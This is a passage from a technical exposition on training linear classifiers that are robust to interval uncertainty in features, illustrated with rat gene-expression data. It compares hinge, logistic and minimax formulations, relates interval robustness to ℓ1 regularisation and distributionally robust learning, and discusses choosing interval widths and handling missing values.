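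The absolute value around wᵀ(xᵢ − μ) matters, but El Ghaoui and Natsoulis's implementation appears to omit it. A point whose score is 1 below the class mean, with an allowance of 0.3, has a worst-case distance of 1.3. Without the absolute value, the formula gives −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which puts the point closer to the mean than it was with exact data. Splitting w is also no longer harmless, because increasing both pⱼ and qⱼ can shrink the distances of such points and lower the objective.

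A further weakness is that the model holds the class means fixed, on the argument that errors average out over a class. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, since averaging over 36 fibrates of similar precision cuts the standard error by a factor of six. But the interval model does not assume independence. If every fibrate shifts by the same amount towards the other compounds, the true variance stays the same and the gap between the classes narrows, but the formula counts the shift as extra variance and leaves the gap unchanged. The result is therefore not a guarantee over the whole box. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) instead allows for errors in the estimated means and covariances directly, through a simple modification of the input data.

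The intervals do fix one serious defect of the exact-data method. With far more genes than compounds, there is usually a direction w along which all members of each class have the same score but the two class means differ. Both estimated standard deviations are then zero, so the exact-data method would guarantee an error rate of 0%. If all half-widths are positive, the allowance prevents this, because every w that separates the means has at least one nonzero weight.

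The dual of the interval version has a geometric form. Around each class mean is a region that extends by the worst-case standard deviation in every direction, and κ is the factor by which both regions must be enlarged until they touch. With exact data the regions are ellipsoids. Wider intervals make the regions larger, so they touch at a smaller κ.

### How the three problems compare

| | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Minimax probability machine |
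|---|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | Linear programme | Smooth convex problem | Second-order cone programme |
| Variables | 2n + N + 1 | 2n + 1 | 2n + N + 2 |
| Variables, rat data | 17,325 | 17,131 | 17,326 |
| Constraints besides signs | N | None | 2N + 1 linear, 2 cones |
| Assumptions besides the intervals | None | The logistic model, if the outputs are to serve as probabilities | Exact class means; covariances that describe future points |

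The sizes are nearly the same, so they give little reason to prefer one method, but the assumptions differ more. For the hinge and logistic losses, the guarantee on the training loss requires only that the intervals contain the true values. The minimax probability machine gives a bound for new points, but that bound is only as reliable as its moments, which are estimated from a few dozen compounds per class.

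The duals of the hinge and logistic problems have one variable per compound, 194 in all, and two inequalities per gene. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis solved the logistic dual with MOSEK, a commercial optimisation package. Each gene's weight is then given by the solver's multipliers for that gene's two inequalities.

### Making large problems smaller

The linear programme for the rat data has 194 × 17,130 coefficients for the gene weights, about 3.3 million, and nearly all of them are nonzero. Many genes hardly respond to a given compound, but setting their log-ratios to zero is not enough to make the matrix sparse, because a coefficient such as xᵢⱼ − ρσᵢⱼ is still nonzero when xᵢⱼ is zero. To take advantage of the zero log-ratios, the half-widths must also have a simple structure.

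El Ghaoui and Natsoulis therefore combine two steps. First, they set an entry to zero if |xᵢⱼ| ≤ εσᵢⱼ, which keeps the filtered data inside the original box as long as ε ≤ ρ. Second, they write each gene's half-widths as one typical value for all compounds plus a few exceptions. The typical part of the allowance is the same for every point, so one extra variable and one extra constraint can represent it, and the remaining coefficients are mostly zero.

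Training on filtered data at scale ρ protects the original data only at scale ρ − ε, because an interval of half-width ρσ around zero contains the interval of half-width (ρ − ε)σ around any value that the rule sets to zero. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the classifier still withstands errors of up to 0.8σ in the measured values.

*Robust Optimization in Supervised Learning* (El Ghaoui, 2012) bounds how much thresholding the data can worsen a support vector machine that minimises the average hinge loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of w. The original data are exact, and thresholding sets entries of size at most t to zero. Robust training on the thresholded data with a half-width of t gives a classifier whose objective on the original data exceeds the true minimum by at most 2t/λ. The training box contains the original data, so the robust objective is never below the true one. No data set in the box differs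 from the original by more than 2t in any entry, so the robust objective exceeds the true one by at most 2t times the ℓ1 norm of w. The best w has an ℓ1 norm of at most 1/λ, since w = 0 already achieves an objective of 1. With λ = 0.1 and t = 0.001, the excess is at most 0.02. With λ = t = 0.01, the bound is 2, which is too loose to be useful because the minimum objective never exceeds 1.

Some genes can be removed before training without increasing the worst-case loss. If a single value c lies in a gene's interval for every compound, the worst case for each compound is at least as bad as when the gene equals c. A gene that always equals c only adds the constant wⱼc to the score, so setting its weight wⱼ to zero and adding wⱼc to b never lowers any worst-case margin. The rule applies to any gene whose largest lower bound is below its smallest upper bound. It works for both the hinge and logistic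 losses, and it removes more genes as ρ grows.

The method of Nguyen and colleagues for balls screens points rather than features. Their objective includes the squared length of w, so its value rises at least quadratically away from the optimum. If the current classifier and a current solution of the dual differ in value by G, the optimal w lies within √(2G) of the current one. This gives a computable range for each point's lowest margin. The method drops a point if its range lies wholly above 1, and fixes the point's dual variable at its upper limit if the range lies wholly below 1.

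Screening made training 1.07 to 18.96 times as fast on 569 breast cancer samples, depending on the settings, and 1.54 to 9.85 times as fast on 4,601 emails. The comparison used a general-purpose solver, so the gain over specialised software could be smaller.

The method also works for boxes, with one change. If w moves by at most R, the allowance ρσᵢᵀ|w| changes by at most ρR times the Euclidean length of σᵢ, and this bound replaces the corresponding term for balls. The objective must still include the squared length of w, because without it, as in the pure linear programme, a small gap G does not limit how far away the solution is. For the rat data, dropping compounds would save less than dropping genes, since there are 44 times as many genes.

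### Specialised solvers

Much of the recent work on algorithms comes from adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs that an imagined opponent has altered within set limits. If the opponent may change every feature by up to δ, training a linear model is interval training with every half-width equal to δ, and the allowance is δ times the ℓ1 norm of w.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, speed up the logistic case by moving the kinks caused by |wⱼ| from the objective into a constraint. They replace the allowance in the objective with a single variable s, which must be at least as large as the allowance, so the objective becomes smooth. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves (w, s) to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, which requires little more than sorting the weights by size.

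Gradient descent has a much faster convergence guarantee on the smooth version of the objective than on the kinked one. On the kinked objective, its error bound shrinks like 1/√k after k steps, so reducing the bound a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. On the smooth version, the bound shrinks like 1/k, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many steps. With an accelerated method, the bound shrinks like 1/k², and the reduction takes 10 times as many steps.

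A single variable s is enough only because every point has the same allowance. If the half-widths differ between genes but not between compounds, dividing each gene by its half-width makes the allowance the same for every point. If they also differ between compounds, the split into p and q can be used instead. The robust logistic loss is smooth in p, q and b, and setting any negative entries of p and q to zero gives the nearest permitted point. Accelerated methods therefore keep their 1/k² rate for boxes of any shape, but they must store twice as many weights.

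For regression with squared loss, Ribeiro and colleagues use a different algorithm, which solves a sequence of weighted least-squares problems. In a test on the whole genomes of 504 wheat lines, it finished in under five minutes, while the general-purpose modelling tool CVXPY had not converged after a day. The algorithm relies on the fact that any positive number r is the minimum over δ > 0 of (δ + r²/δ)/2, so one can fix δ, solve a least-squares problem, update δ and repeat. Lanckriet and colleagues had earlier trained the minimax probability machine the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues add a tiny constant to keep the algorithm from dividing by nearly zero when a weight or a residual approaches zero. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses both the algorithm and the added constant for a problem without class labels.

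Feng and Paudice (2026) analysed plain gradient descent on the kinked logistic objective with equal half-widths in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. If a classifier through the origin can separate the boxes, the direction of w converges to that of the classifier with the widest Euclidean margin between them, for any constant step size. After t steps, the distance from that direction shrinks only like log log t / log t, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

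For any half-width c between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/c, Feng and Paudice construct data on which the loss after T steps of gradient descent exceeds a constant that depends only on c, whatever the step size. Their data set is a single point, with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ features equal to 1/(4T²). The small features are far below c, so their weights should be zero. But gradient descent keeps moving these weights back and forth across zero, and their combined allowance outweighs the progress on the one useful feature.

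This is a worst case and doesn't predict what happens on ordinary data. At T = 100 the construction needs 1.6 billion features, and on any fixed data set with separable boxes the loss eventually falls, roughly like 1/t. Still, thousands of genes with responses smaller than their noise are a mild version of the same situation, and the remedies are easy to apply. Projected gradient steps on p and q, started from zero, leave the weights of all the small features at exactly zero. Dropping features in advance also works. The model of Feng and Paudice has no constant b, so the shared value has to be zero, and zero lies in the interval of every small feature.

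## Is interval robustness the same as ℓ1 regularisation?

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, to keep the classifier from fitting noise in the training data. In ℓ1 regularisation the penalty is a constant times the ℓ1 norm, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The allowance ρσᵢᵀ|w| is also a weighted sum of the absolute values of the weights, so for boxes, training on intervals is similar to ℓ1 regularisation but not the same. An ℓ1 penalty is an upper bound on the amount the intervals add to the training loss, and the gap between the two can be large.

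### From the allowance to a penalty

Lowering a margin by some amount raises the hinge loss by at most that amount. The same is true of the logistic loss, which rises at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ) as the margin m falls, and this rate is the model's probability of the wrong label. So no point's loss rises by more than its allowance, and adding up the points gives

worst-case loss ≤ Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + ρσᵀ|w|,

where mᵢ is the ordinary margin of point i and σ = σ₁ + … + σ_N is the sum of the half-widths over the points. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus an ℓ1 penalty that charges noisy features more. If one gene's intervals are three times as wide as another's, a unit of weight on it costs three times as much.

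Dividing each gene's values by its total half-width before training would turn the weighted penalty into a plain one. Many people do something similar when they rescale all features to the same variance, which Xu and colleagues interpret as assuming that noise is larger in some directions than in others. But the variance across compounds also includes the differences between the classes. A gene that separates fibrates cleanly varies a lot, and rescaling by variance penalises it for that, whereas rescaling by half-widths from repeated measurements does not.

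### Which points pay

For the hinge loss the gap has a simple form. With Aᵢ = ρσᵢᵀ|w| for the allowance of point i,

worst-case loss = Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + ρσᵀ|w| − Σᵢ min(Aᵢ, max(0, mᵢ − 1)).

The last sum removes the part of each point's allowance that the bound overcounts. This part is zero for a point with a margin of at most 1, so the bound is exact if no margin exceeds 1. It is the whole allowance for a point with a margin of 1 + Aᵢ or more, because no noise within its box can give it a positive loss. The exact problem puts the allowance inside each hinge, so points far on the right side add no loss, whereas the bound adds the full allowance for every point.

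The compound with margin 0.6 and allowance 0.7 has a worst-case hinge loss of 1.1, and the bound is also 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. If its margin were 3, the worst-case loss would be 0 and the bound would be 0.7. With the logistic loss, the bound is never quite exact. At a margin of 0.6, the bound is 1.14 and the worst-case loss is 0.74. At a margin of 3, the bound is 0.75 and the worst-case loss is 0.10.

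Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, compare the robust and regularised logistic problems using a first-order expansion. To that order, robustness adds to each point's loss its allowance times the model's probability of the wrong label. They conclude that robustness and regularisation nearly coincide when the allowance is small and this probability is close to 1. The second condition is hard to meet, though, because the probability is close to 1 only for points that the classifier gets badly wrong.

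The earlier example with eight compounds and one gene shows how much this matters. Exact logistic regression gives w = 1.10, at which six compounds have a wrong-label probability of 0.25 and two have 0.75. Those add up to 3, so a small ρ costs about 3ρ|w| in the exact problem, against 8ρ|w| in the bound. The fitted weights separate quickly as ρ grows:

| ρ | Weight from the exact robust problem | Weight from the ℓ1 bound |
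|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the hinge loss, the exact problem may not have a unique solution. In the example with points (3, 1) and (−3, −1) and half-widths (2, 0.2), the ordinary classifier and both single-feature classifiers can reach zero robust loss at ρ = 1, although the classifier that uses only feature 2 tolerates more than three times as much noise as either of the others.

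The bound does select one classifier, w = (0, 1), which tolerates the most noise. Its penalty is 4|w₁| + 0.4|w₂|, which at a margin of 1 is 1.24 for the ordinary classifier, 1.33 for feature 1 alone and 0.4 for feature 2 alone. The bound selects the most tolerant classifier because, when all points share the same half-widths and ρ is small enough for the ordinary hinge loss to reach zero, minimising the penalty is the linear programme that finds the largest scale at which the boxes can be separated.

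If the half-widths differ between points, the link between interval robustness and ℓ1 regularisation no longer holds, because the penalty depends only on their sum. Suppose a gene has a half-width of 0.1 for 99 compounds and 10 for one. The average is about 0.2, so the gene gets the same small penalty as if its half-width were about 0.2 for every compound, although its value for that one compound could be off by as much as 10.

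Minimising the bound can also give a w of the wrong size. At ρ = 2 the minimiser is still (0, 1), which has a worst-case loss of 0.8, while (0, 1.67) has a worst-case loss of zero. Both put the boundary in the same place, so the choice between them affects the guarantee but not the predictions.

### Why the penalty removes features

Suppose the weight of gene j is zero and we move it slightly in the direction that lowers the ordinary loss. The loss falls at the rate |Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ|, where the aᵢ are the weights on the training points from the dual problems (for the logistic loss, the wrong-label probabilities). The penalty rises at the rate ρσⱼ. If the penalty rises faster than the loss falls, the move increases their sum, so the weight stays at exactly zero. A penalty on the squared length of w has zero slope where the weight is zero, so even a small slope in the loss moves the weight a little,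 and the classifier ends up with thousands of small weights.

As ρ rises, the genes with the smallest pull relative to their total half-width drop out first. If two genes differ equally between fibrates and other compounds but one has intervals three times as wide, that gene drops out at a third of the ρ, as long as the aᵢ stay the same. (The aᵢ shift as ρ grows, so a gene can drop out and return.) A plain ℓ1 penalty ranks genes by pull alone, so it would treat the two genes alike.

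In the exact problem, the penalty for moving gene j's weight away from zero is ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ per unit of weight. No aᵢ exceeds 1, so this penalty is never more than the bound's ρσⱼ, and it is usually much less. When the last gene drops out of a logistic classifier for the rat data, all weights are zero and the model gives every compound a probability of 36/194 of being a fibrate. So aᵢ is 0.81 for a fibrate and 0.19 for any other compound, and the aᵢ add up to 58.6, rather than the 194 they would reach if each were 1. If each gene had the same half-width for all compounds, removing every gene would require a ρ 3.3 times as large in the exact problem as in the bound.

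With the hinge loss, interval robustness may not encourage sparsity at all. If a classifier separates the boxes by more than the margin the loss requires, every aᵢ is zero and using an extra gene adds no penalty. This is likely at small ρ in the rat data, because with 8,565 genes and 194 compounds a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling. The simplex method would still select at most 194 genes, but that limit comes from the number of constraints, not from the intervals.

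### When a penalty is exactly a robust problem

Xu and colleagues proved that regularisation can equal a robust problem exactly, provided that the uncertainty set limits the total disturbance across points. Let δᵢ be the shift of point i, measure its length by some norm, and allow all shifts with

‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_N‖ ≤ c.

This is a budgeted uncertainty set. Assume also that the training data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier puts every point on the side of its label. Then for every (w, b)

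worst-case hinge loss = Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + c‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the most by which a shift of length 1 can change wᵀx.

The proof starts from the fact that a shift of length ‖δᵢ‖ lowers the margin of point i by at most ‖δᵢ‖ · ‖w‖*. The total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖*, however the adversary divides the budget. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, which exists because the data are non-separable. That point is on the sloping part of the hinge, so its loss rises by the full c‖w‖*.

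If the norm of a shift is its largest component (the ℓ∞ norm), the most harmful shift moves every feature by c, and the penalty is c times the ℓ1 norm of w. Measuring each component in half-widths of its interval gives the weighted ℓ1 penalty. If the norm is Euclidean, the penalty is c times the length of w. The standard support vector machine uses the squared length, which produces the same classifiers with a different constant.

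Different assumptions about noise can lead to the same penalty, so one cannot tell from the penalty alone which kind of noise it protects against. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers any set that includes every disturbance of a single point up to some limit and keeps the total disturbance across all points within that same limit. For example, the set may allow only one point to move, or it may restrict the sum of the square roots of the disturbances' lengths.

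The theorem also shows that, if all compounds share the same half-widths and the data are non-separable, the ℓ1 bound is the exact worst case for a total disturbance budget of Nρ half-widths. The intervals allow the same total but limit each compound to ρ half-widths. The budget would let a single compound use the whole total, which for the rat data at ρ = 1 means an error of 194 half-widths. At the same ρ, the penalty therefore guards against more than the intervals do. For a total budget c, the smallest product set that contains all the allowed disturbances lets each of the N points move by c, and the coefficient can be as large as Nc, which Xu and colleagues call overly conservative.

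Non-separability matters most in the setting that motivated interval classifiers, where genes far outnumber compounds. Xu and colleagues note that for separable data the penalised loss may be only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two are still equal for any classifier that leaves at least one point with a margin of 1 or less. But if every margin exceeds 1, the adversary must use part of the budget to bring a margin down to 1 before the hinge loss starts to rise, so a small budget may not increase the loss. The budgeted problem can then have many solutions with zero loss, as the interval problem does.

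Linear regression needs no such condition. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe a result in which each feature j has its own limit cⱼ on the Euclidean length of its errors over all samples. The worst-case length of the residual vector (the differences between observed and predicted values) is then exactly its ordinary length plus Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary can align every feature's error with the residual vector, so their effects add up. Regression has no flat region like the one beyond a margin of 1, where a disturbance has no effect.

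### Does a penalty on top count the noise twice?

Several early robust classifiers kept the usual squared-length penalty and added protection against noise in the features. Bertsimas and colleagues object that this is "double-counting", because the penalty is already a form of robustness, as the theorem of Xu and colleagues shows. They therefore start from the sum of hinge losses alone and make that robust.

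Part of their case confuses two uncertainty sets. They call their robust machine equivalent to the one in Xu and colleagues' theorem, but that theorem limits the total movement across all points, while their machine lets every point move by up to ρ at the same time. Their appendix shows the difference. After a change of variables, the objective has a penalty of Nρ‖w‖*, but each point's loss can fall to −ρ‖w‖*, where ordinary regularisation would stop it at zero. For a point far enough on the correct side of the boundary, this negative loss cancels the point's share of the penalty.

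The objection still holds if both penalties are meant to account for the same errors. In the eight-compound example with ρ = 0.2, the exact robust problem gives a weight of 0.75. Adding the penalty 8ρ|w| for the same noise reduces the weight to zero, which removes a gene that correctly classifies six of the eight compounds.

Independently measured half-widths change the picture. Suppose the boxes cover measurement error, and a further disturbance with total budget c may come on top of it. The proof above applies again, with each point's lowest margin in place of its ordinary one. As long as some lowest margin is at most 1, the worst case is

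Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + Aᵢ) + c‖w‖*.

It is therefore right to use the allowance and the penalty together when there are two separate sources of error, as there are in the rat data. Three measurements per compound show how precisely each gene's activity is known for 36 fibrates, but not how a 37th fibrate would differ from them.

A penalty is also useful for choosing among several w with zero robust loss. In the two-point example at ρ = 1, the Euclidean penalty selects the shortest, (0.61, 0.49), which breaks down at 1.76 times the half-widths. The weighted ℓ1 penalty selects (0, 1.25), which breaks down at 5 times the half-widths. The Euclidean penalty does worse here because it ignores the shape of the boxes.

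Bertsimas and colleagues choose ρ by validation, taking the value that works best on data held back from training, rather than measuring it. Their ρ therefore accounts for every kind of error that hurts prediction, and a second tuned penalty would largely duplicate it. When the intervals are measured, it is sensible to tune the penalty with the intervals already in the model, so that it has to cover only the errors they leave out.

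### Moving probability instead of points

Distributionally robust learning instead lets the adversary replace the training distribution, which gives each of the N points probability 1/N, with any distribution within a distance ε. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. At order p, it is the p-th root of the average of (length of move)ᵖ, minimised over all ways of making the moves. Labels stay fixed if changing a label counts as a move of infinite length.

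At order 1 the budget limits the average move, and the result is a pure penalty. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) reduces such problems to finite convex ones for losses that include the hinge and the logistic loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that logistic regression with Euclidean moves and fixed labels becomes ordinary regularised logistic regression. In general, if the features are unbounded, the worst-case average loss is the ordinary average loss plus ε‖w‖*.

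This equality holds even for separable data, because the adversary can move part of the probability at a point. It takes a tiny share η of the probability at any one point and moves it a distance ε/η towards the wrong side. As η shrinks, the flat part of the hinge becomes negligible relative to that distance, and the average loss rises by almost ε‖w‖*. For gene expression, the worst case is then a vanishingly rare compound with impossibly large responses. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* also handles features confined to a given set, which rules out such moves; the plain penalty is then only an upper bound.

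How a move is measured determines the form of the penalty. If a move's length is its largest component, measured in half-widths, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of w weighted by the half-widths. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) can rule out moves in some directions, and the penalty then ignores the part of w that only those moves could affect. In the simplest case, a gene is known exactly, so its half-width is zero and its weight is not penalised.

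*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) makes the transport cost adjustable. In its regression example, the length of a move is its Euclidean norm after a linear transformation by a matrix L, which determines the shape of the penalty. If L divides each feature by its half-width τⱼ, the features contribute Σⱼ τⱼ²wⱼ² under a square root. Weights on noisier features are again penalised more, but the penalty lacks a separate kink at zero for each weight, so it doesn't select features as the ℓ1 norm does.

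At the other extreme, where the order is ∞, no probability mass may move further than ε. Each point then has its own limit, so the uncertainty set is a product. If moves are measured in half-widths and all points have the same half-widths, this is interval training with ρ = ε. Interval robustness and ℓ1 regularisation are therefore two ends of one family, and the order p determines how freely the adversary can concentrate movement on a few points.

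*Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) gives a formula for the cases in between, valid for small ε. The extra loss is ε times an average of the sizes of the loss gradients at the training points, and the order p determines the kind of average. For the logistic loss, the size of the gradient at a point is ‖w‖* times the probability the model gives to the wrong label. In the eight-compound example at w = 1.10, the penalty per unit of ε|w| is 0.375 at order ∞, where the average is the ordinary mean, 0.43 at order 2, where it is the root mean square, and 1 at order 1 with unbounded features.

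For regression with squared loss, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, obtained an exact formula for every order from 2 to ∞. (Below 2 the worst case is infinite, because the squared loss grows faster than the cost of moving.) The adversary gives each of the N points its own budget tᵢ, subject to a limit on the average of tᵢᵖ, and the loss is the mean of (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)², where rᵢ is the residual. At order ∞ every tᵢ equals ε. At order 2 the budgets are proportional to the residuals, and the loss becomes

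(√(mean of rᵢ²) + ε‖w‖*)².

With moves measured by their largest component, minimising this is the square-root lasso, a standard form of ℓ1-penalised regression.

With residuals of 3 and 1, ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖* = 1, both points are perturbed by 0.5 at order ∞ and the loss is 7.25. At order 2 they are perturbed by 0.67 and 0.22, and the loss is 7.49. The difference is modest because perturbing either point increases its residual, whereas in classification, perturbing a point well on the correct side of the boundary may add no loss. Stefansson and colleagues also show that several properties of the square-root lasso hold for the whole range of orders, including that a good choice of ε does not depend on the noise level in the responses.

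All these formulas use the same norm for every training point, so they can represent differences in measurement precision between genes, but not differences between compounds for the same gene. The interval matrix can represent both.

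## How wide should the intervals be?

The interval matrix needs a half-width for every feature of every point, or about 1.66 million half-widths for the rat data. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true training loss if the intervals contain the true values, but some ways of setting the half-widths don't guarantee that they do.

| Source of the half-width | What it ensures | What it leaves out |
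|---|---|---|
| Rounding (half a unit in the last digit) | The unrounded reading lies inside | Every other error |
| Instrument tolerance | The true value lies inside, if the instrument is calibrated and the operator follows the instructions | Differences between animals or samples |
| Known range of a missing value | The value lies inside | Any hint of where |
| Standard deviation of replicates | Nothing certain | The tails of the distribution |
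| Interquartile range of replicates | Nothing certain | The tails of the distribution |

When a value has several sources of error, their half-widths add, because the errors may all be in the same direction. A tolerance of ±0.03 and a rounding error of ±0.005 give a half-width of 0.035.

Even a stated tolerance may be unreliable. Ferson and colleagues point out that the number after a ± sign may be a sure bound, a standard deviation or a standard error, and that readers often cannot tell which. They also recount a check on 27 historical measurements of the speed of light. If the stated ranges were accurate standard deviations, about 70% of them, or 19, should contain the value accepted today, but only 13 do. If the errors were normally distributed, the true standard deviation was about 1.5 times the stated one. One researcher they cite proposed automatically inflating all stated uncertainties,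 which is what a ρ above 1 does.

### What three measurements can tell

El Ghaoui and Natsoulis took the standard deviation of three measurements as the half-width. If the measurements are normally distributed, the interval within one standard deviation of their average contains the long-run mean 77% of the time and a fourth measurement only 52% of the time. Across the rat data, about 375,000 of the 1.66 million long-run means would lie outside their intervals at ρ = 1.

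Raising ρ to 2.5 gives 95% coverage for any single entry. Covering all entries at once with 95% probability is another matter. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among the entries and works however they depend on each other, requires a ρ of about 3,300. The number is absurd because three measurements sometimes agree by luck: one standard deviation in a hundred comes out at less than a tenth of its true size. (The bound on the loss can survive many misses, since errors in different genes partly cancel, but the boxes no longer guarantee it.)

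Training also favours features with small half-widths, so it tends to favour those that look less noisy in the replicates than they really are. Pooling each gene's standard deviations across compounds helps. If a gene is equally noisy for all compounds, the root mean square of its 194 standard deviations is typically within 4% of the true value. But pooling gives every compound the same half-width for that gene, which loses one of the attractions of the interval matrix.

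El Ghaoui and Natsoulis mention the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the measurements, as an alternative. With three measurements, the usual interpolation makes it half the distance from the smallest to the largest, so one extreme measurement inflates it despite its reputation for resisting outliers. For 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, it is 0.3, the same as the standard deviation.

### Fixing ρ or tuning it

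If the half-widths are real bounds on the errors, ρ should be 1. A smaller value leaves out some possible errors, and a larger one makes the classifier needlessly conservative by including impossible ones.

If the intervals are only estimates of spread, researchers usually choose ρ by cross-validation, which holds back each part of the data in turn. Bertsimas and colleagues include ρ = 0 among the candidates, so they choose a robust classifier only if it has a better validation score than the non-robust one.

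A tuned ρ is a regularisation parameter, not an estimate of the noise. The worst-case loss still bounds the loss for errors of up to ρ half-widths, but the actual errors may be larger. If training compounds are plentiful and new compounds are measured exactly as they were, ordinary logistic regression approaches the lowest average loss that any linear classifier can have on such measurements. Validation by that loss will therefore push ρ towards zero, however noisy the measurements are. With few compounds and many genes, validation may select a large ρ even for precise data, because it limits overfitting.

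El Ghaoui and Natsoulis tried values of ρ down to 10⁻⁶ and still found differences in test error between their methods. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, the boxes are a millionth as wide as the measured spread and contain almost none of the noise, so protection against noise is very unlikely to explain those differences.

### When the classifier collapses

If ρ is too large, every weight becomes zero and the classifier gives all compounds the same prediction. The dual of the robust logistic problem shows exactly when this happens. Its weights aᵢ, the wrong-label probabilities, must satisfy Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0 and

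|Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ for every feature j.

Let N₊ and N₋ be the class sizes. If w = 0, the best b gives every point a probability of N₊/N of being positive. So aᵢ is N₋/N for a positive point and N₊/N for a negative one. With μ₊ⱼ and μ₋ⱼ for the class means of feature j, and σ̄₊ⱼ and σ̄₋ⱼ for the classes' average half-widths, the two sums become

Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ = (N₊N₋/N)(μ₊ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ) and Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ = (N₊N₋/N)(σ̄₊ⱼ + σ̄₋ⱼ).

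The common factor cancels, which leaves

|μ₊ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ| ≤ ρ(σ̄₊ⱼ + σ̄₋ⱼ) for every feature j.

This condition is sufficient for w = 0 to be optimal. Among all aᵢ with Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0, the values above have the largest total entropy, because they solve the dual of a model with only the constant b. If they satisfy the feature conditions too, they solve the full dual, and w = 0 attains the same value. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails for some feature, a small weight on that feature lowers the ordinary loss by more than the allowance adds.

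Each class has an average box, centred on the class mean, whose half-widths are ρ times the class's average half-widths. The classifier collapses exactly when the two boxes meet.

In the example with points (3, 1) and (−3, −1) and half-widths (2, 0.2), the gap between the class means on feature 1 is 6 and the half-widths add up to 4, so feature 1 stops separating the average boxes at ρ = 6/4 = 1.5. Feature 2 has a gap of 2 and a sum of 0.4, so it stops separating them at ρ = 2/0.4 = 5, and from there on w = 0 is optimal. For the eight compounds with one gene, the class means are 0.5 and −0.5 and the half-widths add up to 2, so the weight should reach zero at ρ = 1/2 = 0.5, and the fitted weight did.

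The support vector machine collapses at the same ρ if it uses El Ghaoui and Natsoulis's class weights. With these weights, both classes contribute equally at w = 0, every aᵢ is at its upper limit, and the same cancellation follows. The largest ratio, across features, of gap to summed half-widths is therefore a natural choice for the largest ρ to try in cross-validation.

*Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) measures robustness by the loss of separability, which is different from collapse. The eight compounds are not linearly separable even at ρ = 0, but their gene keeps a useful weight up to ρ = 0.5.

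On the rat data, a collapsed logistic classifier would classify no compound as a fibrate and so misclassify 36 of the 194 compounds (19%). That error rate does not look like a breakdown, so it is worth checking the weights as well.

Wide intervals can also discard a lot of information. Suppose 100 genes have independent noise with standard deviation 1, and each has class means 1 apart. With half-widths of 1 and ρ = 1, the gap between each gene's class means is 1 and its half-widths sum to 2, so all weights are zero. But the sum of all 100 genes has class means 100 apart and a standard deviation of 10. A threshold halfway between those means is five standard deviations from each, and misclassifies fewer than one compound in a million. The collapse condition applies to each feature separately, so adding more such weak features never helps.

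Widening the intervals can reduce accuracy well before the classifier collapses. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) notes that a larger uncertainty set can improve accuracy on strongly perturbed data but reduce it on clean or slightly perturbed data.

### Missing values

Uncertainty sets are sometimes used to handle missing data (Couellan and Jan, 2017, *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*). The safest choice is to give a missing value its full possible range. If ρ is tuned, the half-width of that entry should be divided by ρ, since otherwise the interval includes impossible values or excludes possible ones.

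The collapse condition shows how expensive this is. Let a feature have a range of length R and observed class means a distance D apart, and let a share m of its values be missing in each class. Suppose the observed values are exact. Each missing value enters as the middle of the range with half-width R/2, so the gap shrinks to (1 − m)D and the average half-widths add up to mR. The feature cannot prevent collapse once

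m ≥ D/(D + R).

If a feature's class means are a fifth of the range apart, the feature can't prevent collapse once one in six of its values is missing. The gap between the means can't exceed the range, so a feature with half its values missing can never prevent collapse, however well its observed values separate the classes.

Imputation replaces each missing value with a plausible number, such as the average of the available values. For example, a feature might run from 0 to 10, with observed class means of 6 and 4 and 20% of the values missing in each class. Imputing the overall average of 5 gives class means of 5.8 and 4.2, which differ by 1.6, and the classifier still uses the feature. If each missing value is instead given the full range as its interval, the midpoint means still differ by 1.6, but the average half-widths of the two classes add up to 2, so the feature gets no weight when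 used on its own.

The right treatment depends on why the values are missing. Ferson and colleagues observe that imputation is typically appropriate only if a value's absence has nothing to do with its size, and that nobody can test this without the missing values. If the missing values were all 0 in the positive class and all 10 in the negative class, the true means would be 4.8 and 5.2, and a classifier trained on imputed data would get the direction of the difference between the classes wrong. Using the full range for each missing value protects against this extreme case by giving up the feature.

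Bertsimas and colleagues count imputation among the sources of feature error, which suggests a middle course of imputing each missing value and putting an interval around it. If other features predict the missing values to within 2 units, the half-widths in the example add up to 0.8 and the feature stays in the model. The guarantee then depends on the 2-unit bound being correct.
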